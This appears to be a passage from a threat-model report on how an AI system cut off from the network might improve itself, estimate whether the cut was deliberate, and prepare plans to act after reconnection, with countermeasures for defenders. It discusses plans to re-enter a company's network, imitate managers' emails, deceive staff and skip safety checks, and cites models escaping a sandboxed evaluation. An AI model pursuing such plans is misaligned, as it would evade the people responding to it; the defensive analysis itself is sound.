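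A breakthrough can also speed up whatever comes next. After OpenAI's agents solved the Euler problem, Navier–Stokes became the most promising target, and they started on it again with an important new result. A system that makes such a discovery on the 40th day of a cut moves back to the first row of the table, where one more day is worth 4.6 doublings.

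## Whether a system can improve itself without new data

Longer thinking brings smaller and smaller gains partly because the model stays the same. An isolated system might get past this limit by improving itself, using only what it can access without the network.

### Notes, weights and training methods

A system can most easily improve its notes and tools. It can record what worked, write small programs to reuse later, and revise the instructions included in every call to the model. The weights stay the same, so this takes no more chips than ordinary inference.

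Retraining changes the weights, which makes an improvement part of the model, but it takes much more memory than running the model. A common training setup stores about 16 bytes for each weight, compared with two or fewer to run it. A model with 100 billion weights therefore needs about 1.6 terabytes of chip memory to train and at most 200 gigabytes to run, not counting working space. Training only a small set of added weights takes much less memory.

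A system could also look for better training methods, as AI researchers do. A better method has no effect until somebody trains a model with it, so the system would need enough chips to run many experiments and then do the training.

| Improvement | Chips | Software | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better notes and tools | Those already running the model | An agent loop and storage | To write files that later calls will read |
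| Retrained weights | Several times the memory, for hours or weeks | Training code, and data or tasks to learn from | To start training jobs, save new weights and load them |
| Better training methods | Enough for many experiments, then a training run | Training code and reliable tests | The same as for retraining, and to change the training code |

A rented rack that only serves a model may allow better notes and little else, while a developer's research site could allow all three.

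*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) argues that complete self-improvement would require a system to recover and modify an adequate description of itself, and finds no evidence that current models can do this. But a system can retrain its weights without understanding them, as human engineers routinely do.

Better notes can make a large difference. In *Recursa*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a system on tasks from Harvey, the legal AI company, that require finding evidence in a large collection of documents. The system's agents first summarized the documents and practiced on tasks they had written themselves. Then they attempted training tasks, studied the feedback and edited their own instructions. They kept an edit only if it fixed failures without causing new ones. With the open model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the system fully completed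 55% of new tasks, up from 30%, although the model's weights never changed.

Reading and practice mostly made the agents more efficient. The large rise in completed tasks came when they had training tasks with feedback, which an isolated system would have only if somebody had left scored tasks on its disks. Notes that a model writes without such help may be worthless. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites a benchmark on which procedures written by people raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while those written by language models brought no measurable gain.

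### Self-play, from chess to code

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the best-known program to improve greatly without outside data. It started with the rules of chess, shogi or Go and an untrained neural network. Given a position, the network estimates which moves are promising and who will win. A search program uses those estimates to explore possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's estimates alone would give.

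AlphaZero plays whole games against itself in this way, then trains its network to predict the moves that the search chose and the result of each game. The better network makes the next search stronger. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time, after four hours of training. It later played a 100-game match against Stockfish, winning 28 games and drawing 72. Training took a lot of computing power, with 5,000 specialized chips generating about 44 million games over nine hours.

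AlphaZero could learn from its own games because the rules determined who won, regardless of what the network predicted. Some programming tasks allow a similar check, because a computer can run the code.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends self-play to language models. One model both sets tasks and solves them. In each task, it has to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples. Running the code shows whether the answer is right.

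The model also has to learn to set useful tasks. Zhao and colleagues had it attempt each task several times. Its reward for setting the task was 1 − *r*, where *r* was the share of attempts that succeeded, or zero if all or none succeeded. A task it solved one time in four gave a reward of 0.75. This rewards the model for setting hard tasks but not impossible ones.

Zhao and colleagues provided only one example to start from, a program that returns its input unchanged. After training, a model with 7 billion weights gained 5 points on average on standard programming tests and 15.2 on mathematics tests, even though it had practiced only on code. Larger models gained more. The combined average rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 for the one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. A model from a different family, Llama, gained only 3.2 points and occasionally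 produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found concerning.

The method used no outside tasks, but these models had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code. Self-play improved what they could do with that knowledge.

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) took the idea further with models of up to 30 billion weights. The model writes whole games as programs, with rules, scoring and a hint, then plays them with and without the hint. It gets a higher reward for designing a game if the hint helps a lot, which suggests that the game is difficult but solvable. It also gets a higher reward for games that it wins roughly half the time.

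The largest model's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning rose from 50.2 to 58.3, compared with 53.0 after training on a fixed set of human-designed exercises. But Liu and colleagues found that the model needed fresh ideas for its games, so they showed it passages from 15,000 documents. On a measure of variety where 1 would mean that every game was different, the games scored 0.68 with the documents and 0.04 without them. An isolated system would need a collection of documents stored on its own disks to avoid writing the same few games repeatedly.

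In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) used no human data and started with two untrained models. One writes short programs, and the other learns to predict their output. The researchers rewarded programs that built on what the predicting model had recently been learning. They had first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but a program could earn that reward by adding random bytes.

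The more computing the researchers used, the better the second model predicted real text, images, music and speech, none of which it had trained on. They did use some real text and DNA sequences to choose the training settings. Their models had fewer than 25 million weights, so the method may not work as well at the scale of current systems.

Cowsik and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing patterns that occur in many kinds of data, such as repetition, from facts about a particular world. Computation can generate the patterns, but a model has to learn the facts through contact with that world. Self-play could improve an isolated system's programming but not its knowledge of the outside world.

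### When models imitate themselves

Training a model on its own text can also make it worse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles and had it write new text. They trained the next model on that text and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

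They called this "model collapse." It begins with the loss of rare material. Suppose a fact appears in one document out of 10,000, and each model learns from 10,000 documents that the previous one wrote. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case the next model can't recover it. As more rare material disappears, the output becomes more uniform, and each model also adds its own mistakes.

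Keeping some real data mostly prevents model collapse. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in each generation, performance fell only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that errors kept growing when model-generated data replaced the old data in each generation, but stayed within a limit when it was added to the old data. An isolated system with its original training data on disk could therefore avoid collapse, although the old data would give it no new information.

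In January 2026, the computer scientist Hector Zenil made a more general argument about such loops. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, describes the training data in round *t* as a mixture

*P*′ₜ = *α*ₜ *P* + (1 − *α*ₜ) *Q*ₜ

where *P* is the real distribution of data, *Q*ₜ is what the current model produces, and *α*ₜ is the share of the training signal that is correct or incorrect independently of the model. If the model could learn each mixture perfectly and *α* stayed at 10%, each round would remove a tenth of its remaining error. After ten rounds, 35% of the original error would be left, and after 50 rounds about half a percent.

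If *α* falls toward zero, less and less keeps the model close to the truth, so its small errors accumulate at random and rare outputs disappear. Zenil concludes that a system can't improve without limit by learning increasingly from its own output. He adds that several models teaching one another would have the same problem, because they would reinforce their shared errors.

The share of real data can fall toward zero, as *α* does in Zenil's condition, without causing collapse. This happened in experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, where every generation added more synthetic text. Their method kept all the old data, while Zenil's equation mixes real data only with the latest model's output. The experiments don't refute Zenil's conclusion about unlimited improvement, because avoiding collapse is much easier than improving forever.

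Zenil also says the argument does not apply to self-play with fixed rules. A game result counts toward *α* even if the model played both sides, because the rules come from outside and the model can't change who won. The same is true of a proof checker or a simulator. But Zenil says no perfect verifier exists for most questions about language and the physical world. A system could train a second model as a judge, but the judge could have the same faults, and the system could exploit the weaknesses of a crude automatic test.

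The argument therefore does not rule out an isolated system improving at mathematics and much of programming, but it gives stronger reason to doubt improvement at tasks such as persuasion.

Zenil points out that training a model on its own output can't add information about the world, but such training can still make the model more capable. AlphaZero gained no information in this sense, since the rules of chess already determine the best moves. But nobody could work out those moves directly from the rules, and after training, AlphaZero could find good ones quickly. An isolated system might likewise have enough information to find a serious fault in a stored program and still need months of training before it could do so.

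### Bounded and open-ended improvement

Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside test, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which it also changes the test or the process of improvement. Nearly all the work they survey is bounded. They find that systems improve most when they have formal verifiers such as proof checkers. Ordinary software tests are the next most effective, followed by models acting as judges and, last, a model's own confidence.

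In one experiment, models from three providers criticized and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of real change fell by 55%, and the models increasingly just reworded what they had written. A single outside check in the third round led them to make real changes again.

Even a reliable test doesn't guarantee steady progress. Chen and colleagues describe a coding experiment in which the share of programs that worked on the first attempt rose during training and then collapsed, in some cases almost to zero, although the feedback was correct throughout. An isolated system would have to save earlier weights and notice in time that it should restore them.

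The most autonomous example in the survey is A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion weights. It worked for several weeks without human involvement, choosing data, launching training runs and deciding which changes to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and placed eighth out of about 4,000.

Partway through its run, A-Evolve-Training detected that its scores on its own test kept reaching new highs while its performance on the external target wasn't improving. It then began treating high scores on that test as a warning. Detecting the problem depended on an outside measure of success. An isolated system would need to hold back some test material, and even that would become less useful each time the system used it to choose between versions.

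Chen and colleagues conclude that purely closed loops degrade, but that nobody knows how little outside information is enough to prevent this. They also think that testing can only partly determine which problems are worth working on. This is a strong reason to doubt that an isolated system would improve without limit at everything.

A limit on how much a system can improve without new data is only a weak reason to think the system would be safe. Within that limit, it could still become much better at finding faults in software, and so could do more harm after reconnection.

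### Growth on a fixed set of chips

The strongest version of the worry is an explosion in which each improvement makes the next one easier. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* gives three conditions for this: models keep improving themselves, each new model brings a bigger improvement than the last, and friction does not slow the process. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has studied the idea for more than three decades, told Der Spiegel (2026) that "the only limits are the speed of light and the available computing power." An isolated cluster can't add chips, so any explosion there would have to come from software.

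Let *A* be software efficiency, the amount of capability that a given quantity of computing yields. If *A* doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers, who can then look for further improvements. A simple model of this process is

*Ȧ*/*A* = *k* · *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

The left side is the growth rate of *A*, and *k* sets the starting pace. The exponent *λ* is the return to research effort, so doubling the effort makes research 2^*λ* times as fast. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of *A* slows research by a factor of 2^*β*. Together, these make each doubling of *A* take 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the one before.

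Suppose *β* is 1. If *λ* is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last, so growth continues but slows down. If *λ* is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. All future doublings together then take less than eight times as long as the first, so the formula predicts infinite efficiency after a finite time, though some physical limit would stop growth before then.

A value of *λ* above 1 is hard to justify if better software only adds more copies, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The 3/4 exponent used earlier for human research would be more natural. But *λ* could be higher if better software also made each researcher smarter.

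If the system is cut off for days or weeks, the starting pace matters more than either exponent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year, or doubling every 141 days. The table shows how many times more efficient the software would become at that pace and at a hypothetical pace ten times as fast.

| Length of cut | First doubling takes 141 days | First doubling takes 14 days, *λ* = 0.7 | First doubling takes 14 days, *λ* = 1.2 |
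|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1.03 to 1.04 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 1.15 to 1.17 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| 90 days | 1.5 to 1.6 | 21 | About 7,500 |

Whether growth is speeding up or slowing down makes almost no difference after a week, but at the faster pace it makes a very large difference by 90 days. The last figure mainly shows that the formula is approaching the date at which it gives an impossible result.

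The model also assumes that the system can use every improvement immediately. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes the delay before an improvement appears in a working successor. It compares how much each improvement helps later research, after any losses, with how fast that research gets harder. If the ratio, *R*, is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. More chips can speed up progress without changing whether *R* is above 1.

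With a delay of *τ*, the effect of a small improvement can't grow at a rate faster than

ln(*R*) / *τ*

If *R* is 1.2 and each successor takes 30 days to build, that effect takes at least 114 days to double, no matter how fast the research is. A system could therefore be in the self-amplifying range throughout a month-long disconnection and still gain little. Better notes help much sooner, because the next call can use them.

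### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

AI researchers need to run experiments as well as think, and experiments use chips. On a fixed cluster, chips used to run extra researchers can't be used to test their ideas. The dispute is over how much faster research would go if the amount of thinking grew enormously but the supply of chips stayed the same.

Economists often describe this with a formula in which chips, *C*, and thinking, *L*, count equally at the start:

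Research speed = (½ *C*^*ρ* + ½ *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Both *C* and *L* begin at 1. If *ρ* is negative, each is of limited use without the other, and unlimited thinking can raise the speed to at most 2^(−1/*ρ*) times the original, which is 5.7 times if *ρ* is −0.4 and 32 times if it is −0.2. If *ρ* is zero or positive, there is no maximum. With a maximum of 5.7, the time for the first doubling in the table could fall from 141 days to 25, but not to 14.

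The data don't settle which value is right. Chen and colleagues report that Whitfill and Wu studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and got opposite answers from two models. Thinking could replace computing in their basic model, but not in the one that accounted for the growing size of the most advanced training runs.

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization, argues in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the compute bottleneck may be weaker than economic estimates suggest. Those estimates come from ordinary industries, which have never had a workforce grow vastly larger and more capable while its equipment stayed the same. Better algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips.

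This last point depends on how large the experiments must be. If ideas that work in a small model also work in a large one, more efficient software allows more useful tests. But if researchers must test each idea in a model nearly as large as the best one, and the best models keep using all the available chips, the number of tests hardly grows. Companies value experiments highly. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's spending on computing in 2024 went to research and development, and that only a minority of that research spending paid for the final training of released models.

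Autoresearch (2026), a small project by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, shows what an agent can achieve with short experiments. The agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on one chip, and keeps the change if the model gets better at predicting text it hasn't seen. It can run about 100 experiments overnight. In two days it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. These also worked on a larger model, and together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

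The whole autoresearch loop could run without a network connection. But the total improvement was only about a sixth of a doubling, on code for a small model that runs on a few chips. Developers have probably already found most of the equally easy improvements to their largest models.

Choosing experiments better would also ease the bottleneck. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. It used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts.

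This is strong evidence that an isolated system could do a good deal of useful AI research with limited chips. It also weakens the argument, based on the study by Kirgis and colleagues, that such a system would stall early. The agents in that study ran an older Claude model and lacked the judgment to use their time well. However, the tasks were different, and the graders in that study wanted publishable papers.

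Jaffe and Sherburn found that efficiency on these tasks had been doubling about every three months since December 2025. The gains came from companies releasing new models, so a single model would not improve at the same rate just because three months had passed.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most advanced of their time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. So a cluster of fixed size could produce a much better model. But Kaplan also calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests that finding those algorithms took many experiments.

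The bottleneck argument therefore makes an explosion on a fixed cluster less likely, but gives little reason to expect no progress at all.

### An isolated cluster and a working laboratory

Past rates of progress probably overstate what an isolated cluster could do, because they come from laboratories that kept getting new chips, new data and more staff. Part of the sixfold yearly gain came from running more experiments on more chips each year, so the gain would presumably have been smaller if the supply of chips had stopped growing.

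Research groups also learn from one another. Burtsev extends the model to several groups and shows that improvements can amplify across all of them even when *R* is below 1 in each group alone. One group's new method makes a second group more productive, and some of the second group's discoveries help the first. A network cut removes the isolated group from this exchange, while the rest of the field keeps improving and the responders can use the results.

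OpenAI staff redirected the research during the Navier–Stokes run, but an isolated system would have no staff to do this. It also could not replace a broken chip or cable, so a long training run would need spare machines that software could switch to. Fresh data matter mainly for testing, because a system that keeps using the same tests gets better at passing them than at the work they represent.

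In some ways, though, an isolated cluster could move faster than a laboratory. It has no customers to serve, so all its chips could go to research. A company normally spends weeks checking a new model for faults and dangerous abilities before relying on it, while an isolated system with the right permissions could load new weights as soon as they were ready. Skipping those checks would also make it more likely to load a worse version.

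The size of the cluster determines whether the system can use what it discovers. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 12 days on 100,000 chips, nearly four months on 10,000, and 44 years on a rack of 72. Better algorithms would shorten these times, and retraining an existing model takes far less computing than starting again. But during a network cut of a week or two, only a very large site could train a new leading model from scratch, and it would need to know at the start which method to use. A smaller site would be limited to better notes and some retraining.

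## What a system can find out while cut off, and how fast its plans go out of date

However capable an isolated system becomes, its plans for after reconnection also depend on facts about the outside world, such as which passwords work, which software a company runs and who can approve a request. The system can find many of these facts inside the boundary, but most of them describe the world as it was when the system was cut off.

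### What remains inside the boundary

| Source | What a system could learn from it | Does it stay current during a full cut? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Science, programming, public facts about people and companies | No, and it was already months old |
| Stored documents and code | How the organization works, which software it uses | No |
| Logs and saved notes | What happened before the cut, and local activity since | Only for events inside the boundary |
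| Neighboring machines | Which ones are running, and how busy they are | Yes, but only about the inside |
| Operators | What they type, which files they open, what they ask | Yes |

Training is a cut-off system's largest source of information and usually its oldest. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,713 questions about news events, none of which could have been answered before the event. Grok-4 did well on events up to late 2024. On later events its scores dropped sharply, and it declined to answer 77% of the questions, up from 6.5%. When asked, it gave November 2023 as the end of its training data, which was about a year too early. The date given by OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was about two years too early. A system may therefore misjudge how old its knowledge is, though dated files and the machine's clock can help correct the error.

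Stored documents are newer and more specific than the system's training data. An email archive shows who trusts whom, and a copy of the company's code shows what runs on machines the system can no longer reach.

Neighboring machines mostly show where the boundary is. If the file server still responds but the nightly backup never arrives, the backup machine is probably on the other side of the boundary.

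A system that is fully cut off can get news from outside only through its operators. For example, an investigator who asks it about a particular account reveals that people know about that account. Responders can avoid this by studying a copy of the disks on another machine.

A system that is only partly cut off can learn more. For example, if it can still reach a store of approved software that keeps receiving updates, it can see which faults people outside have repaired. It may also be able to act through whatever connection remains. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in an evaluation designed to keep them off the internet found a way out and reached another company's systems. Those models ran with reduced safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a released model would do the same, but it does show that one weak connection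 can be enough to defeat a partial cut.

### What the cut itself gives away

The length of an outage is also evidence about its cause. Suppose that at one site 95% of lost connections are ordinary faults, and technicians fix 90% of those within an hour and 99% within a day. The other 5% are deliberate cuts, of which 5% end within an hour and 20% within a day. When the connection first drops, the chance that someone cut it deliberately is 5%. If it is still down after an hour, the chance is 33%, and after a day it is 81%. To make this estimate, the system needs only a clock and a rough idea of how long faults usually last.

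A deliberate cut suggests that people are alarmed, and how they made it suggests why. Responders who block one address probably suspect something specific, while those who isolate a whole building probably don't know how far the trouble has spread. If they leave the power on, they may want to preserve evidence, or they may not control the machines.

A model can also get its situation badly wrong. Before Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Andrej Karpathy tested it without an internet connection. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model, whose training data ended in 2024, accused Karpathy of trickery when told the date. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* adds that news articles, images and screenshots of search results did not persuade it, and that it accepted the date only once it had access to live information.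 *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar mistake in which the model, while editing a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI, reasoned that it must treat the text as fiction set in 2025. An isolated system that made this kind of error could mistake a real emergency for a test and plan accordingly.

### How knowledge ages

More often, outdated knowledge leads to errors that are harder to notice. Pęzik and colleagues indirectly asked Llama 3.1 whether factory workers with a certain level of lead in their blood needed treatment or other intervention. New European rules had made that level the legal limit in February 2024. The model relied on older American standards, which allowed more lead, and expressed no doubt.

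Models repeat outdated facts so confidently that their confidence is a poor guide to which facts are outdated. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested this on six open models with 3,511 questions about who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organization or owned a company. Existing methods, which look for signs of error or uncertainty, performed close to chance at identifying facts that had changed since training.

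But the models' internal activations, the numbers they compute on the way to an answer, did contain a usable signal of which facts had changed. A simple classifier trained on those activations ranked a changed fact above an unchanged one 80% to 93% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a simulation where only a fifth of the answers could be checked, the classifier found 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 45% for a measure of the model's uncertainty and 49% for a baseline built on how often such facts tend to change.

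An isolated system with the right software and permissions could use the same method to decide which facts to check first after reconnection. To train the classifier, it would need examples of facts that had changed since the system itself was trained, which dated records on its disks might supply. The classifier can only flag a fact as doubtful, so the system would still have to find the updated fact elsewhere.

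How fast general knowledge goes out of date is less clear. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, generated about 31,500 questions from daily news between 2020 and 2024 and tested eight models on them. Average accuracy on true-or-false questions fell from 64.7% to 50.7% over that period, which is close to chance, although part of the drop came from models refusing to answer. Several models' accuracy fell faster on questions about events after their training data ended. Giving the models news articles helped but didn't stop the decline, and one model sometimes did worse with old articles than with none. Old material in an isolated system's archive could make its answers worse in the same way.

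*FOReCAst* (2025), another forecasting test, found by contrast that models did no better on events soon after their training ended than on later ones. Both results come from models that are now old and depend on knowing when a model's training data ends. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the dates developers give for this can be wrong by a few months.

*Test of Time* (2025) suggests why such studies can disagree. It drew two kinds of question from the same scientific papers. Models usually did worse on papers published after their training when the questions were fill-in-the-blank, which reward remembering the exact text, but not when the questions required several steps of reasoning. These results suggest that what a model remembers goes out of date, but its ability to reason does not get worse.

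All of these studies measure aging over months or years, so two weeks offline would make a model's general knowledge only slightly more out of date. Facts that can go out of date within days are mostly local, such as passwords, software versions and who is on duty, and none of these studies measured those.

### Forecasting without the news

A system might make up for missing news by predicting it. The closest experiment to a network cut is *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026). It replayed the first three months of 2026 one day at a time for AI agents whose training had ended earlier, and asked them 330 questions about events in that period. The agents could not use the web, but they could search an archive that held 7.1 million news articles at the start and grew each day.

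| What the agent running GPT 5.5 could use | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The archive as it stood at the start | 17.9% |
| The archive with each day's news added | 24.8% |
| The news up to a day before each outcome, with each question asked separately | 31.2% |

With the archive frozen, as it would be if the system were fully cut off, the agent still got nearly three-quarters as many answers right as it did with daily news. All the scores are low because Goel and colleagues filtered out easy questions and didn't make the rest multiple choice, so the scores don't mean that four-fifths of the facts in an ordinary plan would be wrong after three months.

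With daily news, the agent's accuracy rose with the amount of reasoning it did, but the highest reasoning setting was no better than the one below it. The agent was also overconfident. It had assigned a probability of at least 50% to more than a quarter of its wrong final answers.

When they can follow the news, the best AI forecasters are now about as good as "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported this in July 2026 for the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the comparison used human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving.

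A more recent contest answers much of that objection, because people and AI systems competed in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals from the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. All 274 bots combined did much worse than the best ten combined.

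An isolated system couldn't search recent news before answering, as these forecasting bots usually do. Its advance plans would also depend on conditional forecasts, such as whether an old account will still work if the connection returns on Friday. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found AI systems significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement, but that AI was probably still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

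Forecasters have also done badly at predicting AI progress. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. A system isolated that August would probably have underestimated the tools that responders had by October.

### Plans with and without feedback

A ship's navigator who can't see land or stars can still steer by compass and speed. If the compass is off by two degrees, the ship will be 3.5 kilometers off course after 100 kilometers and 35 kilometers off after 1,000. Sighting a lighthouse would let the navigator correct the error, however long it had been growing.

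AI agents face a similar choice between planning everything at the start and adjusting as they go. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes agents that observe their surroundings once and then carry out a fixed series of actions, and others that use each new observation to choose the next action. *Large Language Model Agent* (2025), an earlier survey, warns that errors can accumulate when an agent has to stick to its original plan. Each step depends on the earlier ones, so one unnoticed failure can cause later steps to fail too.

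Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of working. Without feedback, the whole plan works 36% of the time. If the agent can notice a failed step and retry it once with the same chance of success, the whole plan works 95% of the time. This assumes that a failure does no lasting damage, but a failed login, for example, might set off an alarm that prevents a second try.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that reliability on long tasks comes from feedback, and that making a model more powerful doesn't make it reliable without feedback. This is too strong, since a model that got each step right 99% of the time would complete a 20-step task 82% of the time with no feedback. But even a more skilled model would fail at a step if somebody had changed the password it needed.

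While cut off from the network, a system gets no feedback on the parts of a plan that involve the outside world, so it has to prepare those parts assuming that what it knew before is still true.

### A plan that rests on ten facts

How long that assumption lasts depends on how many facts the plan needs and how quickly they change. If a plan needs *n* facts, and each lapses independently at a daily rate *λ*, the chance that all of them still hold after *t* days is

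e^(−*n* × *λ* × *t*)

If a plan depends on ten facts, and each independently goes out of date at a rate of 2% a day, the chance that all ten still hold after 30 days is e^(−6), or about 0.25%. The plan is more likely than not to have failed by the fourth day.

A system with time to spare could prepare many plans. If it had 100, each resting on ten different facts, the chance that at least one still held after 30 days would be

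1 − (1 − 0.0025)^100

or about 22%. Real alternatives are rarely so independent. Ten ways of getting into a company's network may all require the same account to exist, and every plan for use after reconnection requires that responders haven't wiped the system first. The last column of the table assumes that all 100 plans share five of their ten facts.

| Days since the cut | One plan still holds | At least one of 100 independent plans | At least one of 100 plans that share five facts |
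|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | Nearly 100% | 90% |
| 7 | 25% | Nearly 100% | 50% |
| 14 | 6% | 99.8% | 25% |
| 30 | 0.25% | 22% | 5% |
| 60 | 0.0006% | 0.06% | 0.05% |

For the first two weeks, whether any plan still works depends almost entirely on whether the five assumptions the plans share are still true. If they are, at least one plan nearly always works, so preparing another 900 with the same assumptions would barely help.

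The 2% rate is invented, and a careful planner would look for facts that last longer. At that rate, a plan that needed only two facts would have a 30% chance of still working after 30 days. A plan that needed ten facts, each with a 0.1% daily chance of lapsing, would have a 74% chance. The design of a widely used program might change that rarely, but a temporary access key might expire within a day.

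The calculation also treats a plan as useless once a single fact has lapsed, which is right for a program that runs automatically on reconnection and can't adapt. But an agent can check its facts after reconnecting and replace the ones that have changed. In the example, an average of 4.5 of the ten facts have lapsed by day 30. If the agent has a 90% chance of finding a working replacement for each lapsed fact, its plan succeeds 63% of the time, compared with 0.25% if it can't revise. Even a 50% chance gives about 8%, which is higher than the figure for the 100 plans with shared assumptions.

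A system that can revise its plan needs much less foresight. But revising takes time, and looking for new facts creates activity that responders can see. An outdated plan therefore protects people best when they watch a reconnected system closely and can disconnect it again within minutes.

Current agents are also bad at abandoning old beliefs. Goel and colleagues gave several models the weakest model's starting forecasts and let them update as news arrived. All the forecasts still scored worse than making none would have, even though the models had information showing that they were losing points. The agents also tended to treat their earlier notes as established fact. A system that had spent a month writing down conclusions about the outside world might trust them too much even once it could check them. Newer models may be better at this, and a system could reduce the problem by marking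 which of its notes were guesses.

### What defenders can change on purpose

Defenders can change facts themselves instead of waiting for them to go out of date. Suppose a system's plans draw on 50 facts about a company, and each plan needs a random ten of them. If defenders change three of the 50, about half the plans fail. If they change ten, 92% fail. They can make even more plans fail with the same number of changes by choosing facts that many plans probably share, such as those about the accounts with the widest access.

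Since an agent can revise its plan, the new facts also have to be hard to find. Renaming every server would break an automatic program, but an agent could list the new names within minutes of reconnecting. If the password is replaced with a random one, the old password gives the agent no clue to it. The change has to be unpredictable too. If staff replace "Autumn2026" with "Winter2026", a system that has read their old emails may guess the new password.

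Besides replacing credentials and repairing software, defenders could change several other things that a plan might rely on:

- **How people confirm requests.** A system with years of stored email could imitate a manager's style. If staff agree in person to confirm payments and access requests by calling a new number, the imitation is no longer enough.
- **Who can approve what.** Requiring a second person from another department breaks any plan that depends on deceiving one particular employee.
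- **Where valuable things are.** Defenders can move sensitive data, backups and copies of the weights to machines that the system has never had access to.
- **When things happen.** Moving backups, maintenance and shift changes to irregular times makes old schedules misleading.

They can also leave some old information in place as a trap. For example, an old password can lead to an empty account that raises an alarm when anyone uses it. The system then has to treat every fact it remembers as possible bait, and checking one may expose the system.

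None of this works if the system learns about the new procedure. An email announcing it to all staff might arrive on a machine the system can read, or operators might discuss it in a chat the system logs. Defenders should tell people in person or by telephone, as CISA already advises for coordinating the response to an intrusion.

Defenders can't change some of the facts a system knows, such as a mathematical result, an employee's temperament or the published design of an encryption method. If the system has found a weakness in a method that millions of devices use, replacing that method could take years, so the system's knowledge would still be useful after any likely cut.

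## Whether a system left alone keeps working towards anything

Well-prepared plans are dangerous only if the system still works towards something harmful. People who fear a system that waits assume that its aim will survive disconnection and that it can stay on task for days or weeks unattended. Either assumption can be true without the other. An agent might finish a month-long job without having any aim of its own, or have a secret aim but make no progress because it spends the month rereading the same file.

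### Agents without a task

Researchers have looked for aims of this kind by running agents without an assigned task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six leading models of the time in a loop that fed each agent's output back to it. The instructions told each agent it had no external task and could do what it wanted. It could only save notes, search them, and message a human operator. Szeider ran each model three times, for ten rounds per run.

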